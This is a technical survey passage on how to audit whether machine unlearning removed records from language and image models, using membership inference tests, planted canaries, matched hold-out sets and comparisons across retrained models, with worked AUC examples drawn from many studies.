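Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with a much stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 reference models on random halves of fixed collections of web text, so that the attack could correct for the difficulty of each record. For each record, the attack compared the target model's loss with the losses of the reference models that had trained on the record and those that had not, to determine which group's losses it resembled more.

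With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had seen each record once. Repetition made the attack more effective. The AUC was 0.62 for a model that trained once on a full dataset and 0.74 for one that trained twice on half of it. Since members and non-members came from random splits, these scores are good evidence of memory.

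A model can have this kind of memory without being able to recite the text. Of the 1,000 records that the attack ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues estimated that reproducing even the easiest of these with 90% confidence would take about 230,000 attempts. An audit that only tests for recitation would therefore miss them.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give a more direct answer in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, whose developer publishes the data and their order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The developer's own run had used the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents, so it showed how the model would have turned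 out without them.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document of each pair inserted once. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The average advantage was 0.022 in log-probability per token, so the probability of a typical token rose by about 2%. One exposure therefore does raise a document's probability, but by very little compared with the differences in difficulty between documents.

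That explains the near-chance results. Min-K% Prob, which uses only the final model, had an AUC of 0.527 on these pairs, and the best test of this kind had 0.566. When Banaei and colleagues compared each document's probability with its probability in the developer's run, the AUC rose to 0.767. Even then, a single threshold for all documents identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Evidence accumulates quickly across a collection, however, and with the same comparison run, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level.

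So the models do remember, but the usual tests mostly fail to detect it. An auditor may be able to tell whether a model remembers a publisher's articles as a group, but can rarely tell whether it remembers one article that it saw once.

The experiment also shows why the reserved records should come from the same source. Banaei and colleagues inserted so many arXiv papers that even arXiv papers they never inserted became more probable, gaining 0.042 per token. That is almost twice the 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained from being inserted itself. If the hold-out set had been Wikipedia pages, most of this general gain would have looked like memory of particular papers. A reserved arXiv paper shares the general gain, so the gain largely cancels when the two are compared.

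### Canaries and their twins

A *canary* is a randomly generated sequence placed in the training data to test its influence later. The same generator can produce any number of *twins*, which never enter the data. Twins come from exactly the same distribution as the canary, so they make an ideal hold-out set. They are also very unlikely to appear on the web, whereas reserved articles may be quoted on pages the model trained on.

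Some of the researchers behind the bag-of-words study had earlier planted canaries in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Meeus and colleagues ran 14 attacks on 500 of these canaries and 500 twins. Three of the attacks gave these AUCs:

| Attack | Inserted 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
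| Min-K% Prob | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Loss compared with LLaMA-2's | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The attack in the last row was the best of the 14 at 100 and 1,000 repetitions. At 10 repetitions another attack scored 0.58, but it fell to 0.46 at 100, so its lead was probably luck. The last-row attack's score of 0.54 at 10 repetitions is not much evidence of memory either, because the bag-of-words classifier also scored 0.54 on these sequences without using the model.

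LLaMA-2 had an advantage as the reference because it also generated the canaries, so it could measure very accurately how predictable each one was. The attack would therefore score below 0.70 on ordinary text. An auditor who generates the canaries can always get the same advantage by using the generator as the reference.

### A valid false-positive rate

If a publisher accuses a developer of having kept its articles, the developer will ask how often the test gives false positives. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that nobody can measure this for ordinary text and a commercial model. Measuring it would require many versions of the model trained without the articles, and an outsider can't produce even one. Testing the same model on other articles doesn't work either, since those articles may simply be harder to predict.

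One proposed solution is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. Despite the random draw, the model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because it has trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages that people wrote about Harry Potter after the books were published.

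In a sound test, therefore, someone must choose the text at random from a known set of alternatives, and the choice must not affect anything else in the training data. A random string hidden in the code of a web page meets both conditions, because crawlers collect it but readers never see it or write about it. A developer's random split of articles that are already public also meets them, because the split is private and cannot influence what else is published on the web.

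The publisher generates 100 strings, picks one at random as the canary and publishes only that one. After training, the publisher ranks all 100 by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the canary, the choice is independent of the model, and each string is equally likely to be the canary. The probability that the canary ranks first is then at most 1/100, which gives p = 0.01. More generally, the probability that it ranks among the first k of N strings is at most k/N.

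This holds for any model, even one that predicts a particular string very easily, because the publisher was no more likely to pick that string than any other. The test doesn't assume normal distributions or require retraining. With 100 strings, the p-value of a single canary can't go below 0.01, but combining several independent canaries can give a lower one. If a model remembers none of 20 canaries, about two should rank in the top 10 of their own sets of 100, and the probability that six or more do is about 1%.

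Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a random pattern in the choice of words, which works on the same principle. The other is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, which would almost never happen by accident. They see no sound way for an outsider to bound the false-positive rate of tests that compare losses on ordinary published text.

### A removal audit with canaries

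Zhang and colleagues wanted to prove that a model had trained on something. A removal audit can use the same test twice, before and after unlearning:

1. Generate 40 sets of 100 strings and choose one string from each at random. Deposit the full list with a third party, so that nobody can change it later.
2. Place each canary in a different article and let the developer train on the articles. The twins stay private.
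3. Rank the canaries in the original model. If they don't clearly outrank their twins, stop, because the test is unable to detect memory.
4. Request deletion of 20 of the 40 articles, chosen at random.
5. Rank all the canaries again in the unlearned model, against the same twins.

The 20 canaries that remain are there to detect general damage. Without them, a model that can no longer predict any text would pass.

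| Canaries in deleted articles | Canaries in kept articles | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the ranks | Still near the top | Selective removal |
| Still near the top | Still near the top | Residual memory |
| Near the bottom | Still near the top | Over-forgetting |
| Spread evenly over the ranks | Spread evenly over the ranks | General damage |

The guarantee about false positives protects only the developer, because it limits how often the audit fails a model that has forgotten, but not how often it passes a model that still remembers. Step 3 protects the publisher, but that protection is only as strong as the margin by which the canaries outranked their twins in the original model.

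### Models built for this purpose

Researchers can compare unlearning methods on existing models that were trained with planted text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, released language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose training data contain inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other realistic texts. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. They also released models trained in the same way without the inserted texts.

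The texts inserted zero times serve as the hold-out set. The plain loss test gave these AUCs on the 8-billion-parameter model with the most training data:

| Inserted text | Once | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from less popular books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wei and colleagues' unlearning benchmark uses texts that they had inserted 256 times. Each method has to remove half of these texts and preserve the other half. Ideally, the resulting model would perform the same on the first half as the model that never saw the texts, and its performance on the second half would not change. None of the three methods they tested achieved this. All three weakened the model's memory of both the texts they were supposed to remove and the similar texts they were supposed to keep.

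Auditors who tested only the forget set would have counted part of that damage as success. Because the texts were split in half at random, a difference in subject or style can't explain why the kept texts were damaged too. The result applies to texts that a model has memorised thoroughly, and is weaker evidence about an article that a model saw once.

### Limits

The canaries in CroissantLLM were less predictable than natural writing, and Meeus and colleagues note that models memorise such sequences more easily, so a test on them may show the worst case. Unlearning may also affect canaries differently, since a model that unlearns some random strings may assign lower probability to all random strings, as in the experiment described earlier. Twins would share that change, so the comparison would stay fair. But it would cover only random strings, and removing 20 of those cleanly is weak evidence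 that the same procedure removed 500 news articles.

Repeating a canary makes it easier to detect but less like the records people ask developers to remove. Banaei and colleagues found that, for arXiv papers, the effect on probability grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. By comparing against the developer's run, they detected 6% of papers at a false positive rate of 1% after one exposure, and 79% after eight. An auditor should therefore insert canaries at several frequencies, including that of the real records, and report each result separately.

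When a text is inserted also affects whether the final model remembers it. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. A developer should spread its canaries through training in the same way as the records they stand for, or the model may forget the canaries while still remembering the records.

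The most serious problem is that a developer might recognise the canaries, since a filter can easily find random strings in a page's hidden code. Filtering them out before training would make the audit impossible, but step 3 would reveal that. A developer who waits for the deletion request, however, could unlearn the strings and pass the audit without unlearning the articles.

Training a model to do well on a known test is not hard either. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) measure deletion by how much less probable a record becomes after unlearning, comparing deleted records with kept ones. They then train the unlearned model directly on that measure. For the three methods that had needed this step, the AUC rose by more than 0.30. They present this as a way for a provider to give users evidence of deletion. It also means that a provider can produce the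 evidence on purpose, so an auditor should not disclose which strings and score the audit will use.

Canaries that look like ordinary writing are harder to single out. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a headline, and inserted one of each pair at random. The publisher could do the same by writing two headlines for every article and flipping a coin to choose which to publish. A model that remembers nothing should assign the published version a higher probability about half the time. Over 500 articles, chance would typically move that share by only about two percentage points.

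Other websites will quote a headline that reads naturally, which brings back the Harry Potter problem. The model may assign a higher probability to the published version because it trained on those quotations, even if the developer has removed every article. The publisher could instead vary a dull sentence deep in each article, which few people would copy and a filter would be unlikely to flag.

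## Match samples after the fact

Most removal requests concern a model whose developer didn't randomise which records went into training. The auditor has the forget set and a pool of records that the developer never used, and a blind baseline can probably tell the two apart. The next best option is to pick records from the pool that resemble the forget set. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* treats this as an observational study, like comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't when no researcher assigned it. Here the treatment is inclusion in the training data, and the outcome is the membership score.

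### The matching procedure

The auditor should finish all six steps before querying the model.

1. List every attribute that could affect the score, such as subject, length, date, author, source and format. Subject deserves an exact match where possible. In *WildTrace* (2026), which tests ways of detecting training data, membership scores separated mathematics problems from question-answering tasks with an AUC of 0.95, although both groups consisted entirely of non-members.
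2. Estimate from these attributes alone the probability that each record belongs to the forget set. A logistic regression will do, fitted on one half of the records and applied to the other half, then the reverse. Statisticians call this probability the *propensity score*. Records with the same propensity score have the same mix of attributes in both sets on average, so the auditor can match on one number instead of dozens.
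3. Discard records whose propensity score has no counterpart in the other set.
4. Pair each remaining forget-set record with the closest unused record from the pool, and reject any pair whose scores differ by more than a limit chosen in advance.
5. Check the balance by comparing every attribute across the matched sets, including its spread and its rare values as well as its average.
6. Train a new blind baseline on some of the pairs and test it on others. Both records in a pair belong in the same fold. Otherwise the classifier may learn one record's label and give it to the near-identical partner, which pushes the AUC below 0.5 and can hide a shift.

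If the last step fails and the auditor keeps adjusting the matching and trying again, one version will eventually pass by luck. Setting aside some pairs for a single final check helps catch this. Shihab and colleagues fixed the thresholds for their blind test before scoring any records, and reported the comparisons that failed as well as those that passed.

### Which records the result covers

Suppose the publisher's 500 articles fall into four types, and the auditor has a pool of 1,000 unseen articles. For simplicity, type is the only attribute that matters.

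| Article type | Forget set | Unseen pool | Propensity score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market reports | 300 | 60 | 0.83 | 60 |
| News stories | 150 | 240 | 0.38 | 150 |
| Features | 30 | 700 | 0.04 | 30 |
| Live blogs | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Pairing keeps 240 of the 500 articles. It drops 240 market reports, along with all the live blogs because the pool contains none. Market reports fall from 60% of the original forget set to 25% of the matched one.

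Suppose unlearning worked on the news stories and features but left a residual memory of 1 for the market reports and live blogs. The forget-set article then scores higher in 57% of the matched pairs. If every article had a counterpart, the figure would be 67%. The 57% figure is correct for the 240 matched articles, but the publisher asked about all 500.

Weighting the unseen articles keeps more of the forget set than discarding their counterparts does. If each unseen market report counts five times, each news story 0.625 times and each feature about 0.04 times, the pool has the same mix as the 480 articles with counterparts, and the figure becomes 66%. This estimate is less precise because most of the weight falls on 60 market reports. The 1,000 unseen articles give only about as much precision as 144 equally weighted ones would. The live blogs remain excluded under any weighting.

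An auditor who discards or reweights records should report the remaining records by type. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* makes the choice of records explicit by requiring the evaluator to specify a target distribution, the population of records over which the test measures memory.

The same paper sets out two conditions for a valid comparison. *Overlap* means that every kind of record had some chance of being in the training data and some chance of being left out. The auditor can see that the live blogs fail this condition. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among records with the same recorded attributes, membership is unrelated to how the records would score if the model had, or hadn't, trained on them. The auditor cannot verify this, because an unrecorded attribute such as paywall status may affect both membership and the score.

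### Sample either side of the cutoff

A training cutoff breaks the overlap condition completely, because every article before it was available for training and none after it was, so matching on the exact date is impossible. *Regression discontinuity* instead assumes that records just before and just after a cutoff are nearly alike except for their treatment. Economists use it to study welfare programmes by comparing families just below an income limit with families just above it.

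Meeus and colleagues applied the idea to OpenLLaMA, a language model with public training data. They took members from 13,155 arXiv papers dated February 2023, the last month before the training data cutoff, and non-members from 16,213 papers dated March 2023. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.534 on these papers, compared with 0.69 when the members came from all years. The membership tests also did little better than chance, with none exceeding an AUC of 0.516 on 200-word excerpts or 0.522 on longer documents.

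Some shift remains even across one month. Das and colleagues rebuilt the set and searched for words that were more common in February, such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent". They flagged papers that contained such words and identified 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, without using the model. The best attack that used the model identified 2.5%, so its result is not evidence of memory.

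A wider window gives the auditor more records and a larger shift. Suppose scores fall by 0.02 standard deviations per month as topics change. With one month on each side, the average dates are a month apart, so b is 0.02 and the AUC without any memory is 0.51. With a year on each side, b is 0.24 and the AUC is 0.57.

The method also needs the true cutoff date. In *Nob-MIAs*, Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) object that declared dates often differ from the real ones. If a developer stopped collecting in January, the February "members" are non-members, and the audit will find no memory because it is comparing two unseen sets. The method also needs enough documents from around the cutoff. arXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, but Meeus and colleagues point out that crime novels, for example, appear far less often.

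Coverage is the main difficulty for a removal audit. If the publisher's 500 articles are spread evenly over five years, only about eight date from the final month. The method is more useful for checking whether a membership test works at all on a given model.

The cutoff can also be a quality score, since developers often keep only web pages that score above a threshold. The rejected pages as a whole make a poor hold-out set, but those just below the threshold make a much better one. For their benchmark, Shi, Xiang and colleagues took members from just above OLMo 2's threshold and non-members from just below it. Among web pages, the average score was 0.01811 for members and 0.01809 for non-members. A developer that rejected some of the publisher's articles this way could provide unseen articles from the same months as the forget set.

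### Matching on the wrong attribute

Matching samples on a single attribute can achieve little, as shown by the Project Gutenberg set that Meeus and co-authors built for their earlier paper. They had matched the books' publication years, but the bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.997. The AUC was still 0.889 after they cut the first and last 10% of each book, where the site's standard text appears.

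The words that still distinguished members from non-members included "mediæval", "colored" and a racial slur. Books that volunteers added to the site later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer offensive terms. The important difference was when volunteers had digitised the books, and perhaps which books they had chosen. Matching on publication year could not correct for either.

LAION-MI, the set of captioned images described earlier, failed even though its creators matched it more carefully. They applied LAION's own image-quality filter to the non-members, trained a classifier on the captions, and kept records that were hard to tell apart. A two-dimensional plot showed the two groups overlapping closely. But 0.3% of the members' captions contained a non-breaking space, one of the characters missing from the non-members' machine-translated captions.

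A difference in 0.3% of records barely changes an average and is invisible in a plot, but Das and colleagues used such differences to reach the blind TPR of 8.9% reported earlier. The balance check therefore has to include rare values, especially if the auditor plans to report TPR at low FPR.

### Strict deduplication can create a shift

Even a random split can lose its balance if someone filters it afterwards. Duan and colleagues filtered the Pile's test set for records that were truly new to the model, which produced a benchmark called MIMIR. Its stricter version uses the 20% limit on shared seven-word sequences described earlier, and its looser version removes only non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues ran their blind classifier on both:

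| Source | Random split | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Web pages | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GitHub | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The filter applies only to non-members. It removes the biomedical papers written in standard phrases and keeps the unusual ones, while the members still include both kinds. On GitHub, code repeats so much that even the looser filter leaves mostly outliers. Meeus and colleagues recommend using the looser filter and excluding GitHub.

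Filtering before matching is better. Shi, Xiang and colleagues removed non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with OLMo 2's training data. They then swapped members in and out until the two sets matched closely, which gave the blind AUC of 0.50 reported earlier.

The filter reduced the benchmark's coverage. It removed every arXiv paper and every record from a collection of mathematical proofs and code. The researchers also dropped a set of instructions because they couldn't find members of the right length.

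The members did not have to pass the phrase filter, so they may still share more long phrases with other training documents than the non-members do. A bag-of-words classifier would miss this difference because it ignores word order.

### Keep only the records a classifier cannot place

Eichler and colleagues tried two ways to repair the Gutenberg set, starting from 7,300 members and 2,400 non-members without the text the site adds. The first picks non-members so that their overlap with other training books has the same distribution as the members' overlap. The second trains a blind classifier on a random sample, applies it to the remaining books, and keeps those whose predicted membership probability is closest to 0.5. They then trained a fresh classifier on each new set and ran an attack that combines 52 membership scores.

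| Selection of books | Blind AUC | Blind TPR at 1% FPR | Attack on OpenLLaMA, AUC | Attack on Pythia, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 3% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Matched on phrase overlap | 0.82 | 5% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Hard to classify | 0.58 | 6% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Matching on phrase overlap reduced the difference in overlap by 84% but barely affected the blind AUC, so overlap was only a small part of what separated the books. Selecting the hard-to-classify books worked much better on average, but it did not reduce the blind TPR at 1% FPR, which was 6% compared with 3% for random books. These figures rest on few books, so the increase may be due to chance.

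The attack still beats the blind classifier on the hard-to-classify books, which could indicate memory, but the other results make alternative explanations hard to rule out.

On Pythia, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.54 on random books to 0.67 on the hard-to-classify ones. On OpenLLaMA, which trained on the same books, the AUC stayed at 0.52. Removing a bias should not have such different effects on two models, so selecting those books may have changed something besides the bias.

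Matching changed which books the result covers. It keeps older additions that look like recent ones, and vice versa, so none of the books are typical of their group. It can use at most a quarter of the smaller pool, which limits each final set to 600 books.

### Generate the hold-out set

If no suitable records exist, an auditor can try to generate some. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) does this for *dataset inference*, which combines several membership scores over many excerpts to test whether a model trained on a whole collection. Maini and colleagues' original method needs a private hold-out set from the same distribution, such as an author's unpublished drafts.

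Zhao and colleagues first showed that this method fails easily. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on some of them, and compared two groups of posts that the model had never seen. The test falsely detected training data in all five variants, with p-values of 0.002 or less. They attribute these false positives to differences in topic between the posts.

Since the split was random, those differences arose by chance, and a valid test should allow for them. This one didn't, probably because it treated excerpts from the same post as independent. An auditor with 25 excerpts from each of 40 posts has closer to 40 independent observations than 1,000.

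They then compared four ways of generating a hold-out set, using a bag-of-words classifier and a small neural network that also takes account of word order:

| Generation method | Bag-of-words AUC | Neural network AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases the text | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 completes a shortened text | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| A model learns to prefer natural text to generated text | 0.502 | 0.589 |
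| A model fine-tuned on the author completes short excerpts | 0.500 | 0.522 |

GPT-4's versions were easy to spot partly because they overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover". The third method would have passed a bag-of-words check but failed the stronger one. For the fourth method, Zhao and colleagues cut the documents into excerpts of at most 64 tokens, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on some of them, and had the model write new endings for the others. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the hold-out set.

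Generated text tends to be simpler than human writing, so it is easier for a language model to predict. This makes b negative in the formula d = m + b, which can cancel out real memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare two classifiers, one that uses the membership scores and one that doesn't, as Kazmi and colleagues did. Without this comparison, the test was positive whether or not the model had been trained on the text. With GPT-4's paraphrases, the comparison never detected training, because the text alone already separated the sets too well for the scores to add anything.

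The full method gave the right answer at the 5% significance level for all 16 parts of the Pile it was tested on, though four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values just above the threshold, between 0.06 and 0.09. The signal was also small. Adding the membership scores raised the AUC only from 0.538 to 0.556 on the blog posts that the model had trained on, so an unlearned model that kept half of that memory would be hard to detect.

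In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to produce a variation of each suspect image, and these variations serve as the non-members. The generator leaves fine traces that would distinguish the variations from the suspect images. The researchers therefore also pass the suspect images through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs them and leaves similar traces. Skipping this step increased the error.

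The method estimates what share of a collection a model trained on, with an average error of 0.058 for one model. A similar estimate would suit a removal audit, but the experiments exclude collections the model never trained on, which is the case a successful removal should resemble.

### Is after-the-fact correction reliable enough?

Das and colleagues call the removal of biases after the fact "highly brittle" and say the datasets they examined should probably be discarded. They prefer models with a random split, which doesn't help a publisher dealing with a finished commercial model. They do leave room for strict filtering combined with strong blind baselines.

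Meeus and colleagues are somewhat more willing to use such data. Their recommended benchmarks include the one-month arXiv set as a possible supplement to random splits, though they warn that some shift may remain. They see similar limits in Eichler and colleagues' methods, because it is hard to remove known biases without adding new ones and hard to measure any that remain.

For small effects, the evidence supports Das and colleagues. The one-month arXiv set is among the best-matched sets here, but its remaining differences are large enough to account for the best attack's success. A single exposure to a text typically raises the AUC of a usual test by only a few hundredths, so a matched comparison cannot determine whether a model remembers articles it saw once.

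The conditional view is reasonable for large effects. Suppose several different blind classifiers score about 0.53 on the matched sets, while a membership test on the model scores 0.95. A shift could explain that gap only if it strongly affected the model's scores and every classifier missed it. This is possible, as the DALL-E images showed, but it becomes less likely with each new kind of classifier the auditor tries. A publisher whose articles the model saw hundreds of times might get a result like this.

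### When the auditor cannot hold comparable records

The law sometimes rules out matching. For example, an auditor checking whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse images cannot collect similar images for comparison. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, simulated this problem with harmless data. They built each attack without any examples of one class, then tested it on that class.

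Attacks based on *shadow models*, which imitate the target model on data the auditor controls, did badly. A shadow model trained without a class assigns it almost no probability. Any higher probability from the target model then looks like memory, even for images the target model never trained on.

*Quantile regression* did better. It learns from permitted non-members how high images with given features usually score, then sets each image's threshold so that only 1% of similar non-members should exceed it. Across 20 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, it identified 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1.4% for a leading shadow-model attack. When trained on only a tenth of the classes in ImageNet, a larger dataset, it also identified about 3.8% of members from the remaining classes.

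If a model remembered 1,000 prohibited images, this test would flag about 38 of them, compared with 10 by chance. The difference is clear evidence about the collection only if the FPR is 1% for images of this kind. If the true FPR were 3.8%, a model with no memory of the images would also produce 38 flags. Thaker and colleagues prove that the FPR carries over if a linear function of the learned features describes how the mix of records changes when the missing class is included. They could check this condition approximately because they had the missing images.

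An auditor can get some idea of the risk by withholding each permitted class in turn and measuring how far the FPR drifts from 1%, though the prohibited class may still behave differently from all of them.

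## Compare the same records across models

The closest match for an article in the forget set is the article itself. If an auditor scores it in two models, only one of which trained on it, its subject, date, length and wording are the same both times and can't explain a difference in loss. Suppose a market report has a loss of 2.1 in the unlearned model and 2.3 in a model retrained without the forget set, while a long feature has losses of 3.1 and 3.3. The feature is much harder to predict, but the unlearned model's loss is 0.2 lower on both articles, as expected if that model still partly remembers them.

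This comparison requires models that differ only in their training on the forget set, which can be as difficult to arrange as matching records. A retrained model was trained on none of the 500 forget-set articles, so it may predict one of them less well partly because it never saw the other 499. It is the right reference for a request to remove the whole set, but comparing against it doesn't isolate the original model's memory of a single article.

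### Fixed-data and fixed-model audits

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using a membership attack in unlearning research. A *fixed-data audit* applies the attack to the forget set in the original model, where the records are members, and again in the retrained model, where they are not. A *fixed-model audit* trains the attack on the retrained model, with the retain set as members and test records as non-members, then applies it to unlearned models. An unlearning method does well if the attack is about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the retrained one.

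The fixed-data audit never examines the unlearned model, so it can't determine whether unlearning worked. It tests the attack, by checking whether its answer changes when the records stay the same and only their membership changes. Chen and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-100 image classifier. These are some of their results for a random 10% of the training images:

| Attack | Accuracy | Forget set called members, original model | Forget set called non-members, retrained model |
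|---|---|---|---|
| BlindMI, one-class version | 89.2% | 99.9% | 78.5% |
| Confidence threshold | 84.5% | 96.7% | 72.3% |
| RMIA | 77.8% | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| LiRA | 63.7% | 96.6% | 30.8% |
| Merlin | 50.5% | 46.7% | 54.2% |

LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that uses shadow models, classifies 69% of the forget set as training data for a model that never trained on any of it. An auditor who saw 69% for an unlearned model might report a serious failure, although complete removal gives the same figure. LiRA performs better in other studies, and its weakness here may be partly because Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models. Merlin, which measures how the loss changes when the image changes slightly, does no better than guessing.

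The fixed-model audit compared two unlearning methods, SalUn and SFRon. Under the strongest attacks, SFRon was generally closer to retraining when the researchers removed one class or a random 5% or 10% of the images, and SalUn was closer when they removed half. But the size and even the direction of the difference varied with the attack, so a benchmark that uses a single attack could rank either method first.

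A fixed-data audit is a reasonable way to choose the attack beforehand, provided it resembles the actual removal request. BlindMI's one-class version was the most accurate attack for every random forget set, but LiRA was the most accurate when the forget set was a whole class, at 94.4%.

### What a retrained model cancels

PrivLeak, the relative difference between the unlearned and retrained models' AUCs, also compares the same records across models. In the formula d = m + b, the gap between the forget and hold-out sets is m + b in the unlearned model and b in the retrained one, so subtracting the second gap from the first leaves m. PrivLeak instead subtracts the AUCs, which are not proportional to the gaps, and divides the result by the retrained model's AUC.

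This example keeps the residual memory at 0.5 and changes only the shift. If the retrained AUC is 0.10 in MUSE's orientation, the forget set looks like members even though the retrained model was never trained on it. The conventional AUC is then 0.90, and inverting AUC = Φ(d/√2) gives a shift of b = 1.81. Adding the memory gives the unlearned model a gap of 2.31 and a conventional AUC of 0.949, or 0.051 in MUSE's orientation. PrivLeak is then (0.051 − 0.10)/0.10, or −49%. The table repeats the calculation for two other shifts. Its last column shows the most residual memory a model could have and stay within MUSE's 5% tolerance.

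| Shift | b | Retrained AUC (MUSE) | Unlearned AUC (MUSE) | PrivLeak | Memory within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −28% | 0.09 |
| Forget set looks like members | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −49% | 0.04 |
| Forget set looks like non-members | −1.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −8.5% | 0.32 |

Readings of the same memory differ almost sixfold, and the tolerance is about eight times as lenient in the last row as in the second. These shifts are large, but some sets in the earlier blind-baseline tests were at least as easy to separate.

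Converting both AUCs back to gaps before subtracting removes the distortion. With conventional AUCs,

m = √2 × [Φ⁻¹(unlearned AUC) − Φ⁻¹(retrained AUC)]

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. This gives 0.5 in all three rows. An auditor who has the scores themselves can subtract the average hold-out score from the average forget-set score in each model, divide by the standard deviation, and compare the two results. It is better still to subtract each record's score in one model from its score in the other first, because this also removes the noise due to some records being harder than others. Banaei and colleagues' comparison with the developer's own run worked this way.

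The correction works only if b is the same in both models. If the unlearned model has collapsed, as after gradient ascent on MUSE's Books corpus, it may have no gap, and the formula gives −b.

For the same reason, the auditor still needs a hold-out set. Suppose the forget-set articles have an average loss of 2.3 in the retrained model and 2.4 in the unlearned one, so they seem over-forgotten by 0.1. If the loss on unseen articles of the same kind rose by 0.2, the unlearning procedure did general damage. Without residual memory, the forget-set loss would also have risen by 0.2, rather than 0.1. The hold-out articles no longer have to be as predictable as the forget set, but the procedure's side effects have to change both sets' scores by the same amount. Unseen articles on the same subject are therefore still the best choice.

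### Per-record likelihood tests

A single retrained model gives one score for each article. With many models, the auditor can find out how an article's score varies and judge each article against its own range:

1. Train many models on similar data, some with the article and some without it.
2. Run the unlearning procedure on each model. If the model trained on the article, remove it along with the other forget-set records. If it didn't, remove only the others.
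3. Score the article in every model and fit a curve to each of the two groups of scores.
4. Score the article in the audited model. Divide the height of the "trained and unlearned" curve at that point by the height of the "never trained" curve.

Suppose both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on a loss of 2.2 for models that unlearned the article and 2.4 for models that never trained on it. A loss of 2.25 in the audited model gives a ratio of 2.7 in favour of earlier training. If the article were harder to predict and every loss were one point higher, the ratio would still be 2.7. When the curves are accurate, a model that never trained on an article has at most a 5% chance of giving a ratio of 20 or more, however predictable the article is.

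U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues' attack on individual images, was the first of these tests for unlearning. It takes its "never trained" scores from retrained models. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that this can be misleading, because unlearned and retrained models respond differently even to records that neither was trained on. Unlearning changes the scores of records it wasn't meant to remove, so comparing an unlearned model with retrained ones can make this side effect look like memory.

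The RULI framework runs two tests. The privacy test uses unlearned models to compare records they unlearned with records they never trained on. It measures what an outsider with access only to the unlearned model could learn. The efficacy test compares the unlearned model's response to a record with the responses of models that never trained on that record and never went through unlearning.

The results can be very different. On CIFAR-10, Naderloui and colleagues tested Scrub, which trains the model to diverge from its old predictions on the forget set, and ℓ1-Sparse, which deletes the smallest parameters and then trains further on the retain set:

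| Unlearning method | Privacy test, accuracy | Privacy test, TPR at 1% FPR | Efficacy test, accuracy | Efficacy test, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-Sparse | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| Scrub | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

ℓ1-Sparse leaves little evidence of which images the model unlearned, yet its model is easy to tell from a retrained one. That is not a privacy leak, as Naderloui and colleagues acknowledge, and deleting parameters could have changed the responses to many images. It does mean that a regulator who requires a model equivalent to retraining would fail ℓ1-Sparse, while one who asks only whether the records are still identifiable might pass it.

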